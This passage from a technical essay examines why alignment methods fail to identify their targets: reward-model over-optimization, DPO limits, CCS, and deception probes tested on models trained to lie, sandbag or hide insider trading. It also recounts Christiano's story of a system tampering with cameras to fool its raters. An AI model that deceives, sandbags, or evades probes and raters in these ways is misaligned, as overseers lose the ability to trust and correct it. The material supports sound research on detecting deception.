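where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained chatbot from the original and τ is the price of moving away. Perfect training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small τ therefore concentrates the chatbot on whatever the reward model scores most highly.

Suppose the reward model has learned quality plus 0.5 times length, as in the earlier length example, and quality and length each follow a standard normal distribution among the original responses. Suppose also that users dislike responses of unusual length, so a response's true value is its quality minus the square of its length. After training, average quality is 1/τ and average length is 0.5/τ. The reward model's average score has then risen by 1.25/τ, and the average true value has changed by 1/τ − 0.25/τ².

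| τ | KL | Gain in reward-model score | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 15.6 | 6.25 | −1.25 |

The true value rises at first because the score partly measures quality, then falls as responses become too long, a pattern called over-optimization. Leo Gao and colleagues studied it in 2023 and, according to Dong and colleagues, found that learned scores diverge from true rewards along smooth curves as optimization pressure increases. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) uses economic theory to reach a similar conclusion, that training on human feedback improves welfare when the learned reward matches true quality but can amplify the error when the two diverge.

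Over-optimization can occur even when the labels capture the right preference, because a reward model trained on too little data overrates some responses by chance, and optimizing a chatbot against it will favor those responses. To check whether the problem is too little data or the wrong target, a team can train separate reward models on two halves of its labels, optimize a chatbot against one, and score the responses with the other. If the second model's scores stop rising while the first model's continue, the chatbot is exploiting errors specific to the first model's sample, and more labels should help. If both keep rising while independent judges see no improvement, the two models share an error.

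Even a shared error may come from missing data, because the original labels may cover few responses like those the chatbot now writes. The team should therefore ask the original annotators to compare some of the new responses. If the annotators dislike what the reward model scores highly, adding their comparisons to the training data is a sensible repair. If they like responses that the independent judges consider worse, more of their labels will not help. With a reward model trained on unlimited labels of the same kind, the true value in the table would still peak at τ = 0.5, and optimizing further would still make the chatbot worse.

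### When the chatbot cannot express the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) went wrong in the first section's three-response example because it can fit only the rewards that some setting of the language model expresses. Gopalan and colleagues proved that it chooses, among these, the reward r that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) × KL(true chance that a beats b ‖ chance under r)

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(a, b) is the number of times the dataset compares a with b. With unlimited data, the counts matter only if the model cannot express the true reward.

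In the example, the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. With τ = 10, the chatbot's single parameter, θ, can express only rewards of the form (10θ, −10θ, 0). Most comparisons are between the first and third responses, whose rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets θ close to 0.1, which lowers the average reward from 2.000 to 1.968. The two-stage method first fits a reward model that can represent all three rewards, then finds the chatbot's best setting, θ = −0.05, which raises the average to 2.017.

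The repair by Gopalan and colleagues, AuxDPO, lets the fitted reward vary in extra directions that do not affect the best setting of the language model. Since θ only trades the first response against the second, the best θ depends only on the difference between their rewards. AuxDPO can therefore add the same amount to both, or any amount to the third. The true rewards then have an exact fit:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

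The first part corresponds to θ = −0.05, the two-stage answer. The derivation assumes that training changes the chatbot only slightly. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently outperformed DPO on new human preferences in tests with real language models. But the only problem AuxDPO corrects is the limited range of rewards, so if annotators overrate long answers, it will fit that bias too.

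### Changing how labels relate to reward

A different model of how people choose can change what the same labels reveal. Researchers usually assume that someone who compares two stretches of behaviour prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

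regret = best total available at the start − (rewards collected + best total available at the end)

One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has not yet lost any reward, so the usual model ranks it higher. A model based on regret accounts for the coming crash and ranks the second car higher.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes do not. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes no comparison between stretches of equal length, but the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

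To see which model describes people better, they taught participants a delivery game with known rewards and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model's average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the probability typically given to the choice people made was about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model's advantage is real but modest. It led to near-optimal policies more often than summed reward when trained on roughly 20 to 90 preferences, but both models always did with about 180 or more.

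The evidence comes from one small game, and the regret model assumes that people recognize good decisions. The regret model gives the same predictions as the usual one when two stretches of behavior begin in the same state and finish the task with predictable results. Two complete replies to one prompt meet these conditions, so the choice of model makes little difference for ordinary chatbot comparisons. It is more likely to matter when annotators see only part of an AI agent's work on a long task.

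Richer feedback adds information that ordinary comparisons cannot, however many are collected. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which opinions of each response follow a bell curve with its own mean and spread. Pairwise choices cannot identify both, but comparing each response with two fixed standards can. Suppose one standard sits at 0 points and the other at 1. If 84% of people place a response above the first and 50% place it above the second, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. The bell curve is an assumption, and it would poorly describe the users split 51 to 49, whose opinions form two separate groups.

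More detailed comparison labels can also make fitting harder. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the approach of Skalse and colleagues to comparisons with four possible answers. It shows that the resulting loss always has a shape that can leave training stuck at a poor solution. A disappointing result may therefore come from an optimization error rather than a failure of the richer labels.

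Developers who expect their objectives to change can also separate prediction from preference. Gans gives conditions under which training a model for accurate probabilities and weighting the outcomes afterwards is at least as good as building preferences into the training. In the length example, a team could predict quality and length separately, then change the weight on length without collecting new labels. This works only if whoever sets the weights can apply them well, and Gans shows that building preferences into the training can be better when they cannot.

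### How exact the reward must be

A good reply to much of this is that developers want a well-behaved chatbot and don't need the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues show formally that most of the ambiguity they found is harmless if the aim is to compute the best policy in the environment where the data came from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that training on human feedback can produce useful policies even though the comparisons only partly identify the reward. In the delivery game, too, the less accurate model of human choice still led to near-optimal policies once it had enough data.

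Limiting how far the chatbot can move makes an inexact reward safer still. Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a way to stabilize training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. In the over-optimization table, a chatbot trained with τ = 0.5 gains 1.00 in true value from a reward model that is wrong about length, but it would have gained 2.00 at the same τ from a reward model for quality alone. The reward model's score doesn't show where to stop, because it increases with every row of the table. Finding a safe τ takes at least a few independent judgements of the target.

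The penalty also cannot correct a reward that ranks the main options in the wrong order. In the example of the divided users, suppose A is worth 0 on average and B is worth 4.39. A chatbot that gives each response half the time averages 2.20. Training it against the fitted reward with τ = 1 shifts it only to 51% A and 49% B, which averages 2.15, while training with no penalty makes it always give A and average 0. The penalty therefore prevents nearly all of the damage, which is enough for a developer who can accept a small loss relative to the original chatbot. But a developer who wants the chatbot to always give B and average 4.39 cannot achieve this by adjusting τ, because training shifts the chatbot towards A at every setting.

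## Probes whose labels cannot separate two concepts

Like a reward model, a probe can fit its training labels perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If two concepts would give every training example the same label, the labels cannot determine which concept the probe follows. Neither more examples of the same kind nor a more powerful probe will fix this.

### What accuracy leaves open

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the language model represents the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random tag. Nothing in ELMo's training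 would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing which tag went with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

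The larger network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task and could memorize most of the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of this control task. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The task therefore hardly resembles language, and a probe that only memorizes does best on it. This makes selectivity a rough guide, though a high score on random tags still proves that the probe can memorize.

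Control tasks do not help when the probe reads something that the model represents but that isn't the target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a simple argument. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest, so both probes have an AUROC of 1 for service. But changing only the sentence about food from praise to criticism changes the second probe's score for service.

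Klein found this in practice with linear probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Several probes had AUROCs statistically equivalent to the best probe's. But reversing only the opinion of the food in a review moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

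In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels because people cannot label questions they cannot answer, and a model trained to please people may repeat their mistakes. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS takes a yes-or-no question and creates two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model processes both, and a linear probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the text is true. If these are p₊ and p₋, training minimizes the average of

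[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every text. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could achieve a low loss by detecting the last word.

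CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, against 67.2% for the language models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When wrongly answered questions were put at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent under negation.

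Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

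No probe can achieve a lower loss, so a perfect detector of even word counts has the same loss as a perfect detector of truth. A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any set of questions, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value changes the probe's answers to those questions but leaves a symmetric version of the loss unchanged.

This is non-identification, so the gap is structural for any refinement that only lowers the loss. Neither a better optimizer nor a million more questions would break the tie. The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and that training might happen to favour truth.

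Experiments suggest that contrast-consistent search (CCS) tends to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting values. The probes no longer predicted whether the reviews were positive, and many identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is ambiguous because the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and has no consistency condition, so the consistency loss in CCS probably contributed little.

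A future method could require more kinds of consistency than CCS does. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to identify the model's own knowledge, because language models also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent. This is a conjecture, but it sets a useful standard: any new method needs a reason to expect that it will find what the model knows rather than what someone else believes.

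### Labels that agree on every training example

Labels remove the tie in CCS only if they come from cases where the candidate concepts differ. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu built a game to show what happens otherwise. The prompt gives a language model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always means 1.

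| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, perhaps because nobody has yet caught the model lying. The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in all of these conversations, so training a probe for either one involves the same computation and produces the same probe.

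The researcher then applies this probe to rivals, where the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the positives and negatives turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. For any probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs and therefore, by the identity above, 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The activations still encoded the truth, since a probe trained on allies and rivals together, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on them. The ally-trained probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

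Reversing the ally-trained probe would also give 0.994 on rivals, but the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. The mixed-trained probe also could not have worked by combining the prescribed answer with who was asking. The true value equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of the answer and the asker's identity can express that rule.

The identity doesn't determine which concept an ally-trained probe will follow. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. A probe can therefore score low even when the model's information about the truth is intact, but training on allies doesn't always produce a low score.

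Retraining a probe for each new condition creates a related problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different instructions to deceive rivals, trained a probe on allies under one of them, and tested it unchanged under the other fourteen. Its AUROC for the truth on rivals ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes retrained on allies under each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the unchanged probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, so more tests of that kind would not have revealed the difference.

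Keeping a probe unchanged is not always better than retraining it. When Jayabahu moved probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit from the lengths of two queues, one fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores shows whether a change in score might come from the probe rather than the model.

The mixed-trained probe had about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers. The extra data is still unlikely to be the main explanation, because a shortage of data usually pulls AUROC towards 0.5, while an AUROC of 0.006 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

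Two limitations are more serious. The first is that the main game has one-letter answers and a prompt that states the bit, so the probe may be reading the bit copied from the prompt. In the version with queues, the mixed-trained probe on one model stayed at chance through layer 16 before reaching 1.000, which suggests that it was reading something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in that version. The second is that the remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which a team may lack for the model it is worried about.

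### Whether deception is one concept

A general deception probe relies on different lies having something in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to recognize whether a factual statement came after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the choice of layer.

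With the usual instructions, the probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model had learned. Instructions specifically describing lying under pressure raised the score on those lies to 0.697. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test scenarios reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the activations usually contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers.

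These results do not show that each kind of deception needs its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote test sets for 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three on eight of them, compared with about three expected by chance. The scores of six of the probes correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so those probes probably detect much the same thing.

More expressive probes do not seem to solve the problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on one dataset of lies and tested them on four others from Liars' Bench, a set of lies that open models told in various situations. The table averages their results over the four test datasets and two layers of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

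| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.47 |
| Linear plus products of pairs of activations | 0.42 |
| Two directions, one for truth and one for negation | 0.48 |
| Trained on half of each test dataset | 0.93 |

In a comparison on another model, SAE features did no better than raw activations. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best choice. The 0.93 is an optimistic upper bound, because that probe uses activations taken after a follow-up question and can exploit any quirk of the dataset it is tested on.

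In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. Nearly every transferred probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset, far below chance. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. Jayabahu's game is a reason for caution about this inference, because such low scores can also mean that the probe follows another concept.

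In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) identified wording as a likely confound. In this dataset, 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. They built detectors from the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. To remove the effect of wording, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, their three main detectors for Llama did no better than randomly chosen directions.

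They then built a detector aimed at knowledge itself. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the model being tested could answer and 60 that nobody could, and the researchers put the same denial after every one. The difference in average activations separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The questions are a possible weakness, because a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. When set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested at strict thresholds caught half of the lies. This falls well short of the tolerance in the earlier monitoring example.

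*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that a better way of building the probe did help. Yoo and Skapars trained a linear probe on role-played deception and tested it on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in tests. They identified the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then allowed the probe to use only some of them.

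| Directions available to the probe | Concealed insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen using labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model that chose the 19 directions was given only training examples. It described what each direction seemed to represent and rated how well the direction would carry over to other situations. Restricting the probe to those directions recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading and 25% for underperformance. So role-played and spontaneous deception share some structure, at least in the one 8-billion-parameter model that Yoo and Skapars studied. The gain came from outside judgement about which directions were likely to concern deception, not from a closer fit to the labels, since the restricted probe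 had fewer directions to fit them with.

### Making the rival concepts disagree

Testing a probe in practice starts with listing rival concepts, meaning anything besides the target that could explain the training labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that lie detectors were following three such concepts, and for each one they built a test in which the rival concept and the truth would give opposite labels.

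- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood but has no instruction to state it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.

They also asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther and collected the false answers. For the main test, they placed true and false answers after the same description of the character, so that a probe could not infer the label from the prompt. The table shows AUROCs for four of the linear probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B.

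| Training data | Characters | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

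The third probe comes from by far the largest dataset, with 129,776 replies, yet it has the lowest score for compliance. The researchers built the last probe themselves, using much the same data as the first, plus a third topic and questions whose correct answer breaks the instruction. Its perfect scores are unsurprising, because they designed its training data with these rivals in mind. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, since the training data contained no role-playing characters.

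Passing such tests does not rule out a rival that nobody has listed. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 with the characters. von Klinski and colleagues expect that many more rivals remain, including some that could make their own probe fail.

Once a team has a list of rival concepts, it can sort its training examples by whether the target is present and whether a given rival is. If the two always occur together, the team needs new examples before it does anything else. If only one of the two is present in 50 of 1,000 examples, a probe that follows the rival is still 95% accurate overall but wrong on all 50, so the team should report accuracy on those cases separately. As Klein points out, though, a probe that predicts the target whenever the rival is absent would get all 50 right, so a sound test also includes examples where both concepts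 are present and examples where neither is.

Changing the data usually fixes most of the problem. When Klein trained on reviews in which food and service agreed only half the time, the effect of food on the service score fell from 0.46–0.89 of the gap between classes to 0.02–0.28. Some of the effect remained because the model represents the two opinions along similar directions.

Changing the probe can then help, or can substitute for new data when they are hard to get. In one of Klein's tests, probes classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and changing only the person's gender moved the score by 0.22 of the gap. Removing the directions associated with gender before training cut this to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This works only for a rival concept that the team has already named and labelled. A more expressive probe makes sense when the training data include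 all four combinations of the two concepts and a linear probe still fails on some of them, because a weighted sum may be unable to express the distinction.

The hardest part of building a lie detector is obtaining true labels. A model trained to state a falsehood may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief either way. In either case, it would be a mistake to label the statement a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. This makes a detector's successes and failures on such models hard to interpret.

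Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, for which chance is 0.5. The three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the new models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Their method of checking the labels therefore favours detectors that read the reasoning, and it would not work for a model that keeps its beliefs out of its written reasoning.

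## Rules for stopping

A team that has found the likely fault in its method still has to decide whether to try another refinement. It will decide better if it has agreed in advance on what evidence would lead it to stop. Researchers in several fields have proposed stopping rules, which differ mainly in what a team must know to use them.

### Testing the likeliest failure first

Suppose every part of a project has to work for the project to succeed. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt recommends starting with the part where failure would come to light fastest. If a part takes time t and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

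rate = −ln(p) / t

The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment, so the chance of working for time t without one is exp(−rate × t). This chance must equal p.

Steinhardt compares an easy task, with a 90% chance of success in 30 minutes, and a hard one, with a 40% chance in 4 hours. If failures can appear at any time during a task, the failure rates are 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so it is slightly better to do the hard task first. The order reverses if failures appear only at the end of a task. Starting with the easy task then saves 4 hours in 10% of cases, or 24 minutes on average, while starting with the hard one saves 30 minutes in 60% of cases, or 18 minutes on average. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

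The choice is usually clearer when a structural gap is possible. Suppose a team plans to spend six weeks training a larger reward model, with a 90% chance of success. The team thinks there is only a 50% chance that its labels track quality well enough, and it could find out in a week by collecting independent judgements. The failure rate is 0.018 per week for the training and 0.69 per week for the labels. The team should check the labels first under either assumption, though the training may be more tempting because the team knows how to do it.

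The probabilities are the formula's weak point. Steinhardt says he sorts them into rough categories, and even practised estimates of how long tasks take are off by about 30% on average. The formula also gives only an order of work, without a rule for when a team should give up on an approach whose parts keep failing.

Steinhardt is cautious about giving up on an idea, because a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of its possible implementations. If an approach has three steps that work only in combination, and each can be done in ten ways, it has 1,000 versions. A handful of failures is little evidence about the rest, but an argument that one step cannot work in any version rules them all out. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, which could have been spotted from the first couple of weeks of data. On this view, pessimism about an approach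 is a good reason to try to prove that it cannot work, but not enough reason to abandon it.

### A plausible story of failure

Christiano looks for such arguments before running any experiments. He proposes a way of aligning an AI system, then tries to invent a plausible story in which the system still deceives people and resists correction. The story doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with what researchers know about machine learning and the world. If he finds one, he rejects the proposal as a solution for the worst case and looks for another.

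One proposal is to train an AI system to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plans that should get the best ratings. Christiano tells a story in which the system comes to understand the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way no rater would notice. The raters approve the predicted video because it looks good, although it doesn't show what would really happen. He does not know whether this would ever happen, but sees nothing in the story that contradicts known facts.

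Adding detail to a story about how a proposal could fail tests the story as well as the proposal. Christiano objected to a later proposal by imagining a system that learned to simulate the world in terms of atoms. That story turned out to be inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The objection still stood, because a version in which the system simulates only parts of the world at the atomic level avoids this problem.

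Farquhar and colleagues raised an objection of this kind to contrast-consistent search with their even-word-count probe. A few lines of algebra established it, which no number of failed training runs could have done.

A team that rejects every method with a conceivable failure will reject some that would work well in practice. That may be right for a team seeking assurance about future systems, but not for one that needs a monitor to catch 90 of 100 deceptive conversations next month. Failing to imagine how a method could fail is weak evidence that it is safe, and Christiano expects experiments to turn up problems nobody imagined. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. If the search fails, the accumulated failure stories may at least show what makes the problem hard.

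### Time limits and futility

A time limit requires much less knowledge. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers aim to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is promising, and drop it if they see no sign that it is. They set the limit in advance and preferably review the results with someone outside the project. By the deadline, they want a proxy task on which the findings make a difference. A team that hasn't found one may extend the work once, again with a fixed end.

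They also describe a project that might have been stopped under this rule. Researchers working with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two exploring, without a clear goal, how a language model represents its role as an assistant. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the role, which led to concrete tests, such as checking whether strengthening it makes the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind attributes such successes to good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover, and doubts that most teams have the same advantages. One success also doesn't show how many other two-month explorations produced nothing. But two weeks is clearly too short for some work, especially if a single experiment takes that long.

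Clinical trials use a more quantitative rule, called futility analysis. Partway through a trial, a monitoring committee estimates the chance that the trial will show a benefit if it runs to its planned end. If the chance is small, often below 10% or 20%, the committee can recommend stopping.

Suppose a deception monitor must catch at least 900 of 1,000 test conversations and has caught 168 of the first 200. To pass, it has to catch 732 of the remaining 800, or 91.5%. If it keeps catching 84%, it has practically no chance of passing. If its true rate is 92%, as the team hoped when planning the test, the chance is roughly 70%. But a monitor that good would do this badly on the first 200 less than once in 5,000 tests, so the team shouldn't base its decision on the hoped-for rate.

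This calculation assumes that the monitor stays the same during the test, but a research team changes its method between looks at the results. To judge a series of refinements, the team can fit learning curves to its results and check whether any curve that fits nearly as well as the best one would bring the error within the tolerance on the remaining budget. The team could still miss a late change, such as the sudden drop in WorldPM's training loss after more than 80% of the data.

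### How much a run of failures proves

Bayes' rule shows what repeated failure implies about a structural gap. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the gap is structural for the refinements it has planned. If it is, none of them can bring the error within the tolerance. If it isn't, each has a 20% chance of doing so. After n independent failures,

P(structural) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ)

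Eight independent failures raise the probability from 30% to 72%. But suppose four of the eight refinements changed the learning rate, three enlarged the probe and one added more data. If refinements of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together, the eight failures count as about three independent ones, and the probability rises only to 46%.

| Starting probability of a structural gap | Chance that each refinement works otherwise | After 3 independent failures | After 8 |
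|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 46% | 72% |
| 30% | 10% | 37% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 66% | 86% |

The second row shows that a team learns little from the failure of refinements it never expected to work. A good diagnostic test is more informative. In the main example, each independent failure multiplies the odds of a structural gap by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose that replacing a component with a perfect version leaves the error too high 90% of the time when the gap is structural and 20% of the time when it is not. An error that stayed too high would then multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the probability of a structural gap from 30% to 66%, almost as much as seven independent failures would.

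Whether a 72% probability that the gap is structural is high enough to stop depends on the stakes. At that point, the next refinement has a 28% × 20% = 5.6% chance of working. If success is worth 17 times the effort of one refinement, the expected return is 0.96 times the effort, and the team should stop. After three independent failures, the next refinement has a 10.9% chance of working and the expected return is 1.85 times the effort, so the team should continue. The team only needs to look one step ahead because each failure makes the next refinement less likely to work. If the refinements differ in effort or in their chance of working, the team has to compare them one by one.

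### What abandoned proposals show

Economists have estimated models like this from real decisions. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) studied about 16,000 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer organization that sets technical standards for the internet. Proposers revise their drafts in response to comments until members reach a rough consensus to publish or the proposers give up. Only 24% of the proposals were published.

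The model's estimates imply that 60% of the proposals were good enough to publish, and that each revision of a good proposal had about a 17% chance of a breakthrough. At those rates, five revisions without a breakthrough lower the probability that a proposal is good from 60% to 37%, and ten lower it to 19%.

The estimates also imply that authors abandoned about two-thirds of the good proposals. They did not necessarily quit too early, since Ganglmair and colleagues point out that most publishable proposals have only a modest payoff and that authors may have better uses for their time. In the researchers' simulations of authors who began with mistaken beliefs, over-confidence did more harm than pessimism.

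Alignment teams should be careful about applying that conclusion. A working method for detecting deception might be worth far more, relative to its cost, than an update to an internet protocol, and that would favour persistence. The model also assumes that researchers learn from good news arriving. Ganglmair and colleagues think it suits doubts about an idea's importance better than doubts about a product's safety. An alignment team may instead get conclusive bad news, such as a proof that its labels fit two concepts equally well, and should then stop at once, even if it has tried few refinements.

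A sound approach can also fail because the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, analyses a researcher who cannot tell whether the approach is wrong or the problem is hard. Suppose half of all approaches are sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A month's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. When approach A fails for a month, the probability that it is sound falls from 50% to 33%. If approach B then fails too, A's probability rises to 36%, and if approach C also fails, it rises to 38%. The later failures make it more likely that the problem is hard, in which case a month without success is weaker evidence against A.

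A new approach would still be more likely to succeed in the next month, with a 17% chance against 10% for A. But its advantage shrinks with each failure, and in Wu's model devising a new approach has a cost. Wu proves that the best strategy therefore alternates between new approaches and abandoned ones, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach. A team that stopped only because of failures should be more willing to reopen the work than one that found a structural reason to stop.

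### The case for persistence

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave researchers more latitude than any of these rules does. He described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions and a set of supporting hypotheses, which researchers adjust when results conflict with the programme. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain results after the fact. Lakatos thought that researchers could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, because it might recover.

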